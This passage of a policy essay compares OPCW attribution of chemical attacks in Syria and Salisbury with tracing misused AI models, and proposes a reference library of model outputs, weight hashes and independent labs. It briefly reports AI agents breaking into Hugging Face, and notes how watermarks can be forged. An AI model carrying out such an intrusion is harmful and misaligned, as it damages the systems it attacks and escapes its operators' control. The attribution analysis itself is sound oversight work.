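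Syria and Russia said the attack had been staged. Ian Henderson, a former OPCW inspector, wrote in an assessment that it was more likely that someone had placed the cylinders by hand, and he addressed a UN meeting by video in January 2020. The OPCW replied that he had played only a minor part in the original investigation and had not seen all its later work. The team that reported in 2023 considered staging and found no good evidence for it. The dispute was mainly about engineering, so a better chemical match would not have settled it.

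In March 2018, a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. OPCW inspectors collected their own samples, and the designated laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. In its public summary, the OPCW described the agent as highly pure but did not name its source. High purity suggests a skilled maker but leaves fewer impurities to trace. Britain's defence laboratory said it had not established where the agent was made. Britain based its accusation against Russia on both the chemistry and intelligence, and later charged three Russians.

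Russia denied involvement and said that other countries could make the agent. Its foreign minister also claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found a different chemical, BZ. The OPCW replied that it had put a BZ precursor in a control sample to test the laboratories, and that this control was unrelated to the samples from Salisbury. The BZ claim would have been much harder to rebut without a record of what the controls contained.

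### Evidence from Syria since 2024

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities have cooperated with inspectors. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) reports that the OPCW disclosed a cache of undeclared chemical weapons in May 2026. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). By September it had confirmed that Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

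The cache confirms that the Assad government's declaration was incomplete, as inspectors had long suspected. It also weakens any defence that Syria had given up all its chemical weapons by 2017. It does not show who ordered the attack on Khan Shaykhun, but it may help investigators improve their earlier comparisons. For example, they compared a fragment from Ltamenah with drawings and concluded that it was probably part of a Syrian M4000 bomb. A recovered M4000 would be a better reference than the drawings.

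Access has not changed the team's powers. The OPCW (2026) notes in its fifth report that the team is not a court and cannot make a final finding that a state broke the treaty.

### Why AI models are harder to trace

| Point of comparison | Chemical weapons | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Reference samples | The OPCW kept samples from Syria's stockpile | Public for open-weight models; otherwise the developer has them |
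| Laboratories | Regular tests of identification; blind tests of source-matching are new | No international system of designated laboratories |
| Custody | Numbered seals, control samples and signed forms | Hashes and access records, if somebody made them in time |
| Scarcity | Few makers, and using a stock depletes it | Unlimited exact copies |
| Cost of forgery | Often a chemical plant and dangerous materials | Sometimes only a request to the real model |
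| From source to user | Usually few people have access | Possibly millions of customers |

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material, which inspectors could measure and compare with production records. Stealing part of a stockpile leaves less behind, but copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, so the owner can't discover the copying by checking whether anything is missing.

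An AI model may also leave no part of itself at the scene. Sarin was still present in the crater at Khan Shaykhun ten days after the attack, whereas the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face left a log of their commands but no part of the model.

Even when investigators are certain of a match, it rules out fewer suspects for AI than for chemicals. Few organisations could have had Syrian DF, a sarin precursor, so tracing sarin to it eliminated most suspects. Tracing a phishing campaign to a popular model leaves everyone who uses that model as a suspect. The user of a chemical weapon may also not be its maker, since somebody could capture a bomb, but the two are usually more closely linked than an AI model's developer and its users.

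Evidence is also easier to forge with an AI watermark than with a chemical signature. A forger can get text with a genuine watermark just by asking the model for it, but would have to make or steal a lethal substance to imitate Syrian sarin.

The OPCW already had reference samples from Syria when Khan Shaykhun was attacked, and Syria could not take them back. The most useful records about a closed model, however, usually remain with its developer, which may be the suspect.

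### Where AI evidence is better

A hash match between two weight files is more conclusive than any impurity profile. Unlike chemical samples, weight files don't decay or get used up in testing, so many laboratories can each examine a perfect copy. If investigators have a model's weights, they can often use statistical tests to recognise it even after it has been retrained.

A complete and unaltered transcript can show what an AI agent was trying to do and what its operator had asked for, whereas a soil sample contains no comparable evidence.

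Researchers can also produce test material more easily for AI models than for nerve agents. Making a reference sample of a nerve agent is dangerous and requires a specially licensed laboratory, whereas anyone with access to a model can generate thousands of texts whose origin is certain. Studies of AI attribution can therefore be much larger than chemical ones, although new model versions quickly make their results out of date.

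### What an AI reference library would need

A library of model outputs would be affordable. Storing 10,000 answers of 1,000 words from each of 1,000 model versions would take about 60 gigabytes, and generating them would cost about $130,000 at an assumed $10 per million tokens. The library would also need to record the settings used for each answer, include command logs as well as prose, and sample each new version before the provider retired it.

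Unreleased models are the main difficulty. A public library of samples would not have included the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Developers would have to deposit samples from their internal models as well, preferably before giving those models access to tools.

A central collection of closed models' weights would be a bad idea because it would be an obvious target for thieves. The OPCW has a similar problem, since countries hesitate to share data that could reveal how to make nerve agents. It is considering a database of anonymised entries that a group of experts would check. AI developers could keep their weights, deposit hashes of them with an independent body, and let inspectors run tests on the developers' premises.

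The laboratories should be independent of the developers and located in several countries. At least two should examine each important case, with known texts hidden among the disputed ones. Their regular tests should include models missing from the library, and a laboratory that cannot reliably answer "unknown" for those models should not be designated.

Legal authority would be harder to arrange than the science. The OPCW got its Syrian samples because Syria had joined a treaty and agreed to give up its stockpile. No treaty requires AI developers to deposit anything. A voluntary library would therefore best cover open-weight models, which anyone can sample, and models from companies willing to cooperate. Its coverage would be weakest for secret models run by criminals or intelligence agencies.
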